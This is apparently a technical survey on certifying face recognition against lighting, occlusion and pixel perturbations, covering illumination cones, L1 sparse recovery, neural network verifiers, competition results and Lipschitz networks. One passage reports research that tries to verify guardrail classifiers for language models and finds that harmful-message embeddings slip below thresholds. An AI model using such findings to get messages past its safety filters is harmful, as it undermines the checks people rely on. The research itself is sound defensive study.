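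Another solution is to divide every image by its average brightness $\bar{x}$ before classifying it. The condition becomes $a^{T}x - b\,\bar{x} > 0$. Since $\bar{x}$ is a weighted sum of the pixels, this is a linear rule with no constant term, and the argument for single lamps applies again.

### Lamps in every direction

A lamp can stand anywhere, so a real face has infinitely many single-lamp images. Belhumeur and Kriegman reduce them to a finite number for a matte object with no hollows. For such an object, the earlier formula for matte surfaces, $\alpha\, s \cdot n$, gives the brightness of every pixel that faces the lamp, and the other pixels are black. Three shadow-free photographs, each lit by a different lamp in an unknown position, are usually enough to construct the whole cone. Every image in the cone is a mixture of the images from lamps that graze the surface at two pixels at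 once. If the surface faces in $m$ different directions, there are at most $m(m-1)$ such images, or about 268 million for a 128 by 128 image, and a computer could score them all.

The result would usually be disappointing, because a rule that tells two people apart this way typically gives some pixels negative coefficients. If a lamp can light only those pixels, the score is negative. A useful certificate has to exclude such lamps, as the ratio of 4.83 did for the two lamps above.

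In 1998, Belhumeur and Kriegman used the cone to describe images and did not build a recognition program. They used six photographs of one person, all with little shadow, to generate images with sharp shadows across the nose and under the cheekbones. Georghiades, Belhumeur and Kriegman later built a face recognition method on these cones in *From Few to Many*, allowing for changes in viewpoint as well as lighting.

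Belhumeur and Kriegman also conjectured that the cones are nearly flat, with most of their volume close to a low-dimensional surface. Ronen Basri and David Jacobs explained why in 2003. Each point on a matte surface collects light from the whole half-sphere in front of it, which blurs fine detail in the lighting. They found that nine basis images capture most of what remains. Images from a single viewpoint lie close to a five-dimensional surface. In *Analytic PCA construction for theoretical analysis of lighting variability in images*, Ramamoorthi derived the principal components for this case mathematically, without using photographs.

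Zhang, Mu and colleagues (2013) report in *Toward Guaranteed Illumination Models for Non-Convex Objects* that, for randomly placed lamps, the nine-dimensional model captures on average about 98% of an image's energy (the sum of its squared pixel values). A certificate needs a closer approximation. A 128 by 128 image with a typical brightness of 0.5 has a Euclidean length of 64, so losing 2% of its energy means an error of length about 9, several times a certified radius of, say, 2. The 98% figure is also an average, and Basri and Jacobs acknowledged that such models guarantee nothing under extreme lighting.

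### Cast shadows

Faces have hollows, and noses cast shadows. The illumination cone still exists, but the nine-dimensional model is no longer justified, because pixels at the edge of a cast shadow switch abruptly from bright to dark as the light moves.

Zhang and colleagues built a model with a worst-case guarantee that covers cast shadows. They photograph the object, or render it from a 3D model, under many lamps, one at a time. They then use the cone of all mixtures of these images to approximate the true cone, which contains every image the object can produce under the allowed lighting. Their program accepts a probe if the angle between it and the approximate cone is small enough. They prove that with enough lamps, the program accepts every image sufficiently close to one in the true cone and rejects every image that is clearly further away. The program can still accept a photograph of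 someone else if it lies near the cone.

The problem is the number of lamps that cast shadows require. When a lamp moves by a small angle $d$, the edge of a shadow sweeps across an area proportional to $d$. The squared Euclidean change in the image is proportional to that area, so the change itself is proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$, neighbouring lamps must be about $\varepsilon^2$ apart, and covering a sphere at that spacing takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ lamps. Without cast shadows, the change would be proportional to $d$, and on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ lamps would be enough.

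Their full formula is

$$n = \frac{\text{constant}}{(\alpha\varepsilon)^4},$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the ambient light, which arrives evenly from all directions, relative to the strongest lamp allowed. For $\alpha = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the theorem asks for about $10^{25}$ images. Accepting ten times the error would still leave $10^{21}$.

Ambient light also helps a linear rule. In the two-lamp example, let the ambient image be the average of A's two images, which scores 1.15. A's image under the right lamp alone scores $-0.6$, so the rule classifies every mixture as A if the ambient light is at least 0.53 times as strong as the two lamps together. A minimum level of room light is probably easier to enforce than a ban on lamps in certain places.

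In practice, far fewer images seem to be enough. Zhang and colleagues rendered a face from a 3D model under 2,592 lamps and tested the resulting cone on 1,000 new images of that face and 3,000 images of three other people. The cone classified almost all of them correctly, even with lamps to the side of the face or slightly behind it. Cones built from 19 or 64 lamps, and a nine-dimensional model, did better than chance but often failed. The images were computer renderings that left out light bouncing between parts of the face, so they mainly test the geometry of the shadows.

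### Coverings as sparse errors

A change of lamp affects most pixels, in a way the cone describes. Sunglasses affect few pixels, but can change them to anything. In 2009 Wright, Yang and colleagues, in *Robust Face Recognition via Sparse Representation*, presented a classifier that handles both. Put every gallery photograph of every person, taken under several lamps, into the columns of a matrix $A$, and write the probe as

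$$y = Ax + e.$$

If the gallery represents the range of lighting well, the uncovered face is a non-negative mixture of that person's photographs, so only a few entries of $x$ are nonzero. The error $e$ is nonzero only where something covers the face. The program finds the pair $(x, e)$ with the smallest $\lVert x \rVert_1 + \lVert e \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of their entries, and selects the person whose photographs receive the large weights.

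Using absolute values instead of squares can change which person the program identifies. Suppose a white sticker covers the fourth pixel of A's photograph, giving $(0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 1)$. This differs from A's photograph by $(0, 0, 0, 0.8)$ and from B's by $(0.6, 0.2, -0.2, 0.2)$. The squares add up to 0.64 for A and 0.48 for B, so an ordinary nearest-neighbour program identifies the face as B. The absolute values add up to 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B, so comparing them correctly identifies A. Squaring gives one large error more weight than several small ones with the same total, which is unsuitable when a sticker causes the large error.

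Wright and Ma (2008), in *Dense Error Correction via L1-Minimization*, give an exact condition for the full method to recover the right $x$ and $e$. Apart from a technical requirement on the matrix, we can restate it as follows. There must be a number $z_k$ for each pixel such that

- $z_k$ is $1$ where the covering makes the pixel brighter, $-1$ where it makes it darker, and strictly between $-1$ and $1$ elsewhere;
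- $a_i^{T} z = 1$ for each gallery photograph $a_i$ that makes up the face, and $a_i^{T}z$ is strictly between $-1$ and $1$ for all the others.

For the white sticker, $z = (0.9, 0.6, -0.7, 1)$ gives 1 for A's photograph and 0.8 for B's, so the method recovers A. The condition depends on which pixels change and whether they get brighter or darker, but not on how much they change, so the same $z$ certifies the answer for any covering that brightens the fourth pixel. The linear rule, however, gives the sticker image a score of $-0.4$ and classifies it as B.

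A covering that darkens the first pixel fails the test. With $z_1 = -1$, A's total can't reach even 0.4, because its other three pixels add up to only 1.2. If the covering is black, the program assigns a weight of 0.25 to B's photograph and a weight of zero to A's.

Wright and Ma proved that such failures become rare in large images. Their main theorem applies when any fixed share of the pixels below 100% is corrupted, with the corrupted pixels chosen at random and each one randomly made brighter or darker. As the number of pixels grows, and the number of gallery photographs grows in proportion, the probability that the method recovers every sufficiently sparse non-negative $x$ approaches one. In their experiment with 38 people and images of 8,064 pixels, the method was nearly perfect with up to 60% of the pixels corrupted at random. *Sparsity and Robustness in Face Recognition* (2011) reports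 similar results. The method withstood 60 to 70% random errors, while two methods based on squares failed at much lower error rates.

### Scarves are not random noise

The theorem applies to pixels chosen at random. It does not prove that the program can identify someone with 60% of their face behind a scarf, because a scarf covers a single connected area.

The difference can be seen by applying the exact condition to four pixels. If white stickers cover A's second and fourth pixels, $z = (0.7, 1, -0.9, 1)$ gives 1 for A and 0.8 for B, and the method recovers A. If one white patch covers the third and fourth pixels, no suitable $z$ exists, and the program gives B's photograph a weight of 1.2 and A's 0.2. B is brighter than A at both of those pixels, so both errors favour B, while the errors at the second and fourth pixels partly cancel. Neighbouring pixels in faces tend to vary together,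 so the errors under a single patch are more likely to add up.

A guarantee for "almost all patterns" of error can still exclude the patterns that scarves produce. An image of 8,064 pixels contains fewer than 65 million rectangles, but there are more than $10^{2300}$ ways to choose 60% of its pixels, so the theorem could be true even if the method failed on every rectangle. The directions of the errors are not random either, since dark lenses on a pale face darken almost every pixel they cover. A higher resolution brings the image closer to the limit the theorem describes, but the scarf still covers the same part of the face.

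For a particular pair of dark glasses, an engineer could avoid the random model and search for $z$ directly by solving a linear program. This would give a real certificate, but only for one gallery, one outline and one pattern of lighter and darker pixels. A patterned scarf that could brighten or darken each of 1,000 pixels has $2^{1000}$ possible patterns.

The other premises are also demanding. The theorem treats gallery photographs as small random deviations, of typical length $\nu$, from one mean image of length one. It holds only if $\nu$ is small enough, and one lemma in the proof requires it to be below 1/9. Each photograph, scaled to length one, would then have an inner product of about 0.994 or more with the mean image. In the gallery Wright and Ma describe, the smallest inner product was 0.723, which corresponds to a $\nu$ of nearly 1. The experiment therefore succeeded outside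 the range this proof covers, so the theorem does not explain the method's success on faces. Real photographs also deviate from their mean in structured ways, because of facial features and lighting.

*Fast L1-Minimization Algorithms For Robust Face Recognition* (2010) states the model for well-aligned frontal faces. If the head shifts by one pixel, nearly every pixel changes a little, and the error is no longer confined to a few places. *Sparsity and Robustness in Face Recognition* notes that minimizing squared error works better when small errors are spread over the whole image, particularly if they follow a Gaussian distribution. A poorly lit gallery similarly spreads the error, because no mixture of its photographs matches the uncovered part of the face.

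Covered faces are hard to align. Zeng and colleagues point out that methods which compare faces patch by patch usually line them up by the eyes, which are likely to be covered. They also rank the tests for covered faces from the most realistic, photographs of people wearing sunglasses or scarves, to the least, rectangles and unrelated pictures pasted over the face. They list scattered black and white specks, the nearest equivalent to the theorem's errors, among the artificial coverings.

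Later researchers built the shape of real coverings into the method. One approach adds a Markov random field, a probability model in which a pixel is more likely to be covered if its neighbours are. The program can then identify the whole covered region and leave it out of the comparison. In experiments, this tolerated larger and more varied coverings than earlier methods. But the random-error theorem doesn't apply to the new program, so the evidence for the improvement is experimental.

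### Removing shadows from the gallery

Errors can also be in the gallery. Robust principal component analysis, which Emmanuel Candès, Xiaodong Li, Ma and Wright described in a 2011 paper, tries to remove them before anyone computes an eigenface. It takes a matrix $D$ whose columns are photographs and splits it into $L + S$ by minimising

$$\lVert L \rVert_* + \lambda \lVert S \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad L + S = D.$$

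The first term is the sum of the singular values of $L$, and keeping it small favours a matrix of low rank, whose columns are mixtures of a few images. The second term favours a matrix with few non-zero entries. For one person photographed under many different lights, $L$ should capture the smooth shading, and $S$ should capture the highlights and cast shadows.

Such a split is not always unique. A matrix with a single non-zero entry has rank one and is also sparse, so it could belong to either part. The recovery theorem therefore requires that $L$ has low enough rank and is not concentrated in a few pixels or photographs, and that the errors are few enough and in random positions. Cast shadows violate the last condition because they are contiguous and fall in similar places from one photograph to the next. Glasses can be a worse problem, because if someone wears the same pair in every gallery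 photograph, the dark band has rank one and nothing in the method separates it from the face.

Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of split in 2013, but without needing to recover a true $L$ and $S$. They looked for the simplest pair that keeps the cone of the columns of $L + S$ within a chosen distance of the original cone. The guarantee then holds wherever the shadows fall, random or not. On 648 rendered images of a face, the method simplified the model at every setting they tried, especially when there was more ambient light. The method does not help with glasses, because it preserves the cone of whatever was in the gallery.

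## Verifying deep face networks by bounding their outputs

The exact certificates for eigenfaces work because the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, which makes the worst change to an image easy to find. In a typical deep network, each unit takes a weighted sum $z$ of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs $z$ if it is positive, in which case the unit is active, and zero otherwise. For all images that activate the same units, the network is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so the eigenface calculation applies again. But a network with 300 units has up to $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, combinations of active units.

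The property to prove looks much the same as before. Let $e(x)$ be the embedding before the program scales it to length one, and let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be gallery embeddings of length one. The probe is more similar to A than to B when

$$e(x)^{T}(g_A - g_B) > 0,$$

because dividing by the length of $e(x)$ does not affect the sign. This is a weighted sum of the network's outputs, so we can treat it as one more layer. The verifier has to prove that its output stays positive over the whole perturbation set, for every other person in the gallery. Checking a claimed identity against a threshold $\theta$ is a little harder, because the condition $e(x)^{T} g_A \ge \theta \lVert e(x) \rVert$ includes the length.

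### Why exact verification is hard in the worst case

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. Solving the puzzle means deciding whether true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every clause in a list, where each clause requires at least one of three variables to have a stated value. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every such puzzle in a reasonable time.

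To see how the conversion can work, give each variable an input $x_i$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. The clause "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_3$ is true" becomes the unit

$$\mathrm{relu}\big(1 - x_1 - (1 - x_2) - x_3\big) = \mathrm{relu}(x_2 - x_1 - x_3).$$

It outputs 1 for the only assignment that violates the clause, $(0, 1, 0)$, and 0 for the other seven. The inputs could also take values such as 0.5, so we add the penalty $\mathrm{relu}(x_i) - \mathrm{relu}(2x_i - 1)$ for each variable. The penalty is 0 when $x_i$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

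The network outputs the sum of all the clause units and penalties, which is zero if the inputs solve the puzzle and positive otherwise. Proving the output is positive for every input between 0 and 1 would therefore prove the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that quickly settled every case would quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

The theorem concerns the hardest networks anyone could construct, and a network trained on photographs may be much easier to verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual contest between verifiers. One of its benchmarks consists of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The first attempts to verify these networks took between seconds and days per task, and some never finished. In 2025, three verifiers settled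 all 186 tasks with a limit of about two minutes per task. Two of them also solved all 100 tasks in a benchmark built from random 3-SAT puzzles, although the puzzles were small, with at most 100 variables.

### Interval bounds and linear bounds

The method that needs the least computation is incomplete. It calculates a range for every number in the network. If each pixel can change by up to $\varepsilon$, its range is its value plus or minus $\varepsilon$. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, the verifier uses the low end of each range that has a positive weight and the high end of each range that has a negative weight. A ReLU then turns the range $[l, u]$ into $[\max(l, 0), \max(u, 0)]$. The verifier repeats these steps layer by layer until it has a range for the output.

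Here is a small network for the four-pixel faces:

$$\mathrm{relu}(4x_1 + x_2 - 3x_4) - \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_3).$$

When both sums are positive, the result is the usual score, $3x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - 3x_4$. For the probe $(0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3)$ and changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the two units have the ranges $[1.7, 3.3]$ and $[0.9, 1.3]$. The score is at least $1.7 - 1.3 = 0.4$, so the answer stays A. For changes of up to 0.15, the ranges are $[1.3, 3.7]$ and $[0.8, 1.4]$, and the bound falls to $-0.1$, which is too low to prove that the answer stays A. The true minimum is 0.2. The bound is lower because it uses $x_1 = 0.55$ in one unit and $x_1 = 0.85$ in the other, and no image has both values.

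The problem is even clearer in a network with one input and two separate units that compute the same thing:

$$y = \mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(x) + 0.5, \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

The output $y$ is always 0.5. But each unit has the range $[0, 1]$, so intervals give $[-0.5, 1.5]$ for $y$, which is too loose to prove that $y$ is positive. In a deep network, such errors can build up from layer to layer.

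Linear bound propagation, the method behind a verifier called CROWN, avoids some of this by keeping track of how each unit depends on the inputs. If the range $[l, u]$ of a unit's input $z$ does not cross zero, its output is exactly $z$ or exactly zero. If it does cross zero, two straight lines enclose the output:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{relu}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

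The verifier finds a lower bound on the score by working backwards from the output. It replaces each unit with its lower line if the unit's coefficient is positive, or its upper line if the coefficient is negative, until only pixels remain. The result is a weighted sum of pixels that never exceeds the score, and its minimum is as easy to calculate as it is for eigenfaces.

In the four-pixel network with changes of up to 0.15, both units are always active, so the lines are exact. The two occurrences of $x_1$ combine into $3x_1$, and the bound equals the true minimum of 0.2.

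The one-input network is harder, because both units cross zero. The upper line is $(x + 1)/2$, so

$$y \;\ge\; \alpha x - \frac{x+1}{2} + 0.5 = \left(\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)x.$$

With $\alpha = 0$ or $\alpha = 1$, the lowest value is $-0.5$, which is no better than with intervals. With $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the lowest value is zero and the upper bound is 1. This choice of slopes halves the range, but the bounds still don't prove that $y$ is positive.

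### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound recovers completeness by dividing an unsolved task into smaller ones. Splitting the one-input network at zero gives two cases. For $x \le 0$, both units output zero and $y = 0.5$. For $x \ge 0$, both output $x$, and the linear bounds give $y = x - x + 0.5 = 0.5$. Together, the two cases prove that $y$ is always 0.5.

Neither technique is enough here on its own. After the same split, intervals still give $[-0.5, 1.5]$ for the case $x \ge 0$. We could prove that $y$ is positive with intervals alone by cutting the input into pieces shorter than 0.5, which is easy with one input. But a colour photograph of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 values, and halving the range of each would produce $2^{37632}$ pieces. For images, verifiers therefore usually split on whether a unit is active.

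A split also adds a constraint on $z$ that can tighten the bounds. In the case $z \ge 0$, subtracting $\beta z$ from the score $s$ cannot raise it for any $\beta \ge 0$, so the minimum of $s - \beta z$ over the whole perturbation set is a valid lower bound on $s$ in that case. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which has won the competition every year since 2021, is named after the slopes $\alpha$ and these multipliers $\beta$. It searches for the values of both that give the best bound.

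If the bound is positive for a case, that case is proved. If the verifier finds an image that changes the classifier's answer, it has refuted the property. Otherwise it splits on another unit. Once every unit is settled, the network is linear and a linear program gives an exact result, so the process eventually ends. With $k$ units that cross zero there may be $2^k$ cases, but a good bound often eliminates many at once. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) uses linear constraints to cut away parts of a case that the verifier would otherwise have to search. On one type of control problem, this more than halved the running time.

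### What verifiers solved in 2025 and 2026

Seven verifiers competed in 2025 on 25 benchmarks, which covered malware detection, power grids and sentence classification as well as images. α,β-CROWN came first, followed by NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox. A verifier scored 10 points for a correct proof or valid counterexample and 0 for "unknown", and lost 150 for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raised a verifier's expected score only if it was right more than 93.75% of the time.

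In the main group of 16 benchmarks, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of 2,699 tasks and left 4.6% open. All 124 open tasks involved images. In the other nine benchmarks, it left 143 of 749 tasks open, or 19%. Its results on six image benchmarks varied widely:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, for large photographs | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |
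| TinyImageNet, 200 kinds of object | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 94 | 5 | 1 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its tasks. It left more than a third of the tasks unsolved on the vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. The VGG16 tasks ranged from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 values in the image, and changing one pixel probably leaves most units on the same side of zero.

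The shares of tasks left unsettled are not estimates for typical photographs. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the transformers, the designers removed images that simple linear bounds could certify, and each task had a limit of 100 seconds. More time would probably settle some of the remaining tasks.

The perturbations were also small. For the transformers, each pixel value could change by 1/255, a single step in an ordinary image file. Dark glasses that lower a pixel's brightness by 0.5 change it by about 127 steps. The moving-camera benchmark is closer to a real change of conditions, but it includes movements of only a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of 0.00025 degrees.

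Another benchmark used a specification based on a generative model. It joined a network that distorts handwritten digits to a digit classifier, and each task was to determine whether the classifier was right for a whole range of distortions. α,β-CROWN settled all 72 tasks, proving 65 and finding counterexamples for 7, so the method can work on simple images.

A result of "proved" is not always reliable. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so an unsound verifier loses points only if another program finds a counterexample. To test for unsoundness, one benchmark included 50 tasks with hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found all 50, but NeuralSAT reported 12 of the properties as proved and CORA reported 18, probably because of errors in both programs. On CIFAR-100, NNV reported 190 proofs in 200 tasks, while α,β-CROWN found 29 counterexamples, so the two programs must contradict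 each other on at least 19 tasks. The organisers scored the contest twice, with and without an allowance for rounding errors, and penalised NNV for those 19 only in the count with the allowance.

The 2026 competition took place in Lisbon in July. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 verifiers and 3,618 tasks in 30 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again, followed by a newcomer, Vibecheck, and then PyRAT. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with an AI programming assistant, Claude Code. The VGG16, vision transformer and traffic sign benchmarks moved into the main group, which requires votes from at least half of the participants. This suggests that more verifiers can now handle these types of network.

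Neither competition listed a benchmark for face recognition, so the contest provides no direct evidence about face networks. Participants propose the benchmarks, so there may still be work on face networks elsewhere. Input size alone is unlikely to be the obstacle, since a 112 by 112 colour photograph has a quarter as many values as a VGG16 image. Changes as large as those from glasses or shadows would be harder to certify.

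### Training networks that are easier to verify

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ in how easy they are to verify. We can also write the four-pixel score as

$$\mathrm{relu}(3x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{relu}(x_3 + 3x_4).$$

No pixel now appears in both units. For changes of up to 0.15, the first unit is at least 2.1 and the second at most 1.9, so even plain intervals give the exact minimum of 0.2.

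Engineers can train a network to have weights of this kind. Interval bound training calculates a lower bound on the correct answer's score and upper bounds on the other scores over a small norm ball around each training image. It then adjusts the weights so that the correct answer scores highest even in this worst case. The designers of the CIFAR-100 networks in the competition used CROWN's linear bounds during training for a similar purpose.

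Making a network less sensitive to pixel changes can also make it less sensitive to differences between people. In the earlier example, the photograph of A's twin, $(0.78, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2)$, differs from A's by 0.02 in one pixel. Suppose each twin's photograph must still be named correctly after changes of up to 0.01 per pixel. The image $(0.79, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2)$ is within 0.01 of both photographs, so it would need both names, and at least one twin can't have a correct certificate. Training for a larger radius creates more such conflicts.

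The competition's vision transformers give a rough idea of the accuracy of networks built for verification. They classified 59.8% and 62.2% of unaltered images correctly on CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, while ordinary networks score well above 90%. Special training explains only part of this gap, because the designers also cut the transformers down to two or three layers. Both networks were trained on images that an attack had altered, and only the more accurate one also used interval bounds, with a weight of 1%. That network also had an extra layer and was trained against smaller changes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bounds. The loss of accuracy for faces can't be predicted from these figures, because the differences between people are often subtler than those between a ship and a frog.

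Training a network to be robust and easier to verify does not guarantee a certificate either. Six of the nine networks in a benchmark from the CORA team were trained with this aim, but α,β-CROWN still found counterexamples in 131 of the 180 tasks and completed only 22 proofs.

### Proofs about the last layer only

Another way to avoid the difficulty is to leave most of the network out of the proof. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Red-Teaming* for guardrail classifiers, which detect harmful messages to or from a language model. They trained three, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each turns a message into an embedding $e$, calculates the weighted sum $w^{T}e + b$, and flags the message if the sum is high enough.

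Kezins and colleagues collected the embeddings of 10,000 harmful messages and enclosed them in a box, with its sides aligned to the directions in which the embeddings vary. If $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the limits of the box along direction $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight in that direction, the lowest possible sum is

$$\sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\; w_i u_i) + b.$$

If the lowest score in the box is above the threshold, the classifier flags every embedding in the box. The calculation is exact and takes one pass through the weights, even for a model with eight billion parameters. It uses the same worst-case sum that certified the four-pixel rule.

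Every box failed the test, as did the sets of smaller boxes that the researchers drew around clusters of messages. Some of the 10,000 harmful messages scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds, so any box that encloses them all must contain a counterexample. Running the classifier on those messages would have revealed the same failures without any proof.

Even a successful verification would also have left many harmful messages uncovered. For Llama, a box built from 9,900 of the messages contained only 23% of the held-out harmful messages. Larger regions would contain more of them, but also more harmless messages.

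The researchers also fitted Gaussian distributions to the embeddings and calculated how much of each distribution the classifier would flag: 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. But at the same threshold, BERT flagged 86 of 100 harmful test messages and Llama flagged all 100. The calculation is exact for the fitted distribution, but that distribution probably describes the messages poorly.

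Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs do not cover the part of the network that produces the embedding. They also can't turn a counterexample back into text, so nobody can read the message that would get through or tell whether such a message exists. A counterexample in pixel space, by contrast, is an image that someone can look at. The regions also represent only the kinds of harm in the sample.

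For face recognition, a proof of this type would establish almost nothing, because the last step only compares the weight with the gallery. In the four-pixel example, we can immediately prove that the program answers A for every weight between 0.2 and 0.6, since all of these are nearer to A's 0.447 than to B's $-0.447$. But this region includes B's photograph under the side lamp, which has a weight of 0.268, and the image $(0.8, 0, 1, 0)$, which is not a face. It excludes a photograph of A in deep shadow, $(0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2)$, which has a weight of zero.

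With eigenfaces, we can use the region to bound changes to the image, because projection never makes a change longer. The probe's weight of 0.313 is 0.113 from the nearer end of the region, so no image change with a Euclidean length below 0.113 can move the weight outside it. A deep network, however, can magnify a small change to the image into a large change in the embedding, and a proof about the last layer doesn't bound that magnification.

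## Certificates from Lipschitz constants and from random noise

A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. If we know this constant, or an upper limit on it, we can certify a whole deep network by running it once and doing one division.

### The margin divided by the constant

Let $F(x)$ be the list of scores that a network gives to the people in the gallery, and let $L$ be its Lipschitz constant for Euclidean distance, so that

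$$\lVert F(x + \delta) - F(x) \rVert \le L \lVert \delta \rVert$$

for every image $x$ and every change $\delta$. A's lead over B is $F_A - F_B$. This is the product of $F$ with a list that contains 1 for A, $-1$ for B and 0 for everyone else. That list has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the lead can shrink by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\lVert\delta\rVert$. If $M$ is the margin, A's lead over the closest rival, no change shorter than

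$$r = \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can alter the answer.

For the four-pixel faces, take $\mathrm{relu}(3x_1 + x_2)$ as A's score and $\mathrm{relu}(x_3 + 3x_4)$ as B's. The probe $(0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3)$ scores 2.7 for A and 1.3 for B, a margin of 1.4. The two sums share no pixels and each has a coefficient vector of length $\sqrt{10}$, so the pair of scores has Lipschitz constant $L = \sqrt{10}$. The certified radius is $1.4/(\sqrt{2}L) = 1.4/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.313$, which equals the distance from the probe to the nearest input where the scores tie.

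The formula is not always this accurate. The other network in the previous section uses $\mathrm{relu}(4x_1 + x_2 - 3x_4)$ and $\mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_3)$. It has the same margin at every image near the probe, but its constant is 5.16, so the certified radius falls to 0.192.

A large margin guarantees robustness only if we also know the network's Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

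### Why ordinary networks get useless bounds

For a layer that computes weighted sums, the Lipschitz constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix. A ReLU's constant is 1. The constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants, so an upper bound for the whole network is easy to compute.

This limit is usually far too high, because the direction one layer magnifies most is rarely the one the next layer magnifies most. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together they return the input unchanged and their true constant is 1. Overestimates also compound, so an error of 10% at each of 50 layers makes the product about 117 times too large and the certified radius 117 times too small.

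Measuring the Lipschitz constant more accurately is hard. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, describe this kind of analysis as "extremely time-consuming" for trained face recognition systems. Even an exact value might not help much, because ordinary training does nothing to keep the constant small relative to the margins.

### Layers that cannot magnify a change

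The usual solution is to build the network from layers whose Lipschitz constants are at most 1, so their product is at most 1 however many layers there are. Orthogonal matrices are the natural choice because they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, which avoids shrinking the margins.

Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain such layers. The first adds a penalty during training, proportional to $\lVert W^{T}W - I \rVert^2$, which is zero when the weight matrix $W$ is orthogonal. The penalty brings $W$ close to orthogonal but doesn't guarantee that it becomes exactly orthogonal. The second calculates $W$ from unrestricted numbers with a formula that only produces suitable matrices, such as $W = \exp(\theta - \theta^{T})$. For a 2 by 2 matrix, $\theta - \theta^{T}$ has one free number, and $W$ is a rotation by that angle.

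The third method starts with an orthogonal matrix and makes only changes that keep it orthogonal. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used it in *LipNeXt* to train networks with one to two billion parameters, while most earlier systems of this kind had at most 32 million. Each training step multiplies the matrix by the exponential of a small matrix $A$. Because $A$ is small, a few terms of the exponential's series, such as $I + A + A^2/2$, can approximate it. The approximation errors add up, so after each pass through the training data the program resets every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one.

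Image networks must also combine information from neighbouring pixels, usually by a convolution, which replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapping around at its edges, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or $-1$. Such a convolution just shifts the image and possibly changes its sign. Their network therefore shifts some of its features by one position and uses orthogonal matrices to mix them with the rest.

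Attention, the core layer of transformers, does not fit this scheme. It multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input, so there is no limit to how much it can magnify a change in the input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

A Lipschitz constant of 1 certifies only a tiny radius if the margins are tiny, so training also has to enlarge the margins. One method penalises any training image whose margin is below $\sqrt{2}\,L\varepsilon$, the margin required to certify a radius of $\varepsilon$.

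### Certified accuracy on standard images

*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, a 2023 paper, set records for certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, or 0.14, with 70.1% on CIFAR-10, 41.5% on CIFAR-100, 33.6% on Tiny-ImageNet and 35.0% on ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs. Hu and colleagues report in 2026 that LipNeXt beats earlier Lipschitz networks on all four collections. On ImageNet, the improvement is up to 8% at a radius of 1, and accuracy was still rising with network size.

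More training images also help. Brau and colleagues cite gains of up to 8% from adding artificial images. They also cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. At that rate, a 20% gain would take 16 times as many images.

These radii are small. A 224 by 224 colour image, a common size for ImageNet, contains 150,528 values. A change of length 1 spread evenly over these values alters each by about two thirds of one of the 255 brightness steps, and a change of length 0.14 alters each by less than a tenth of a step.

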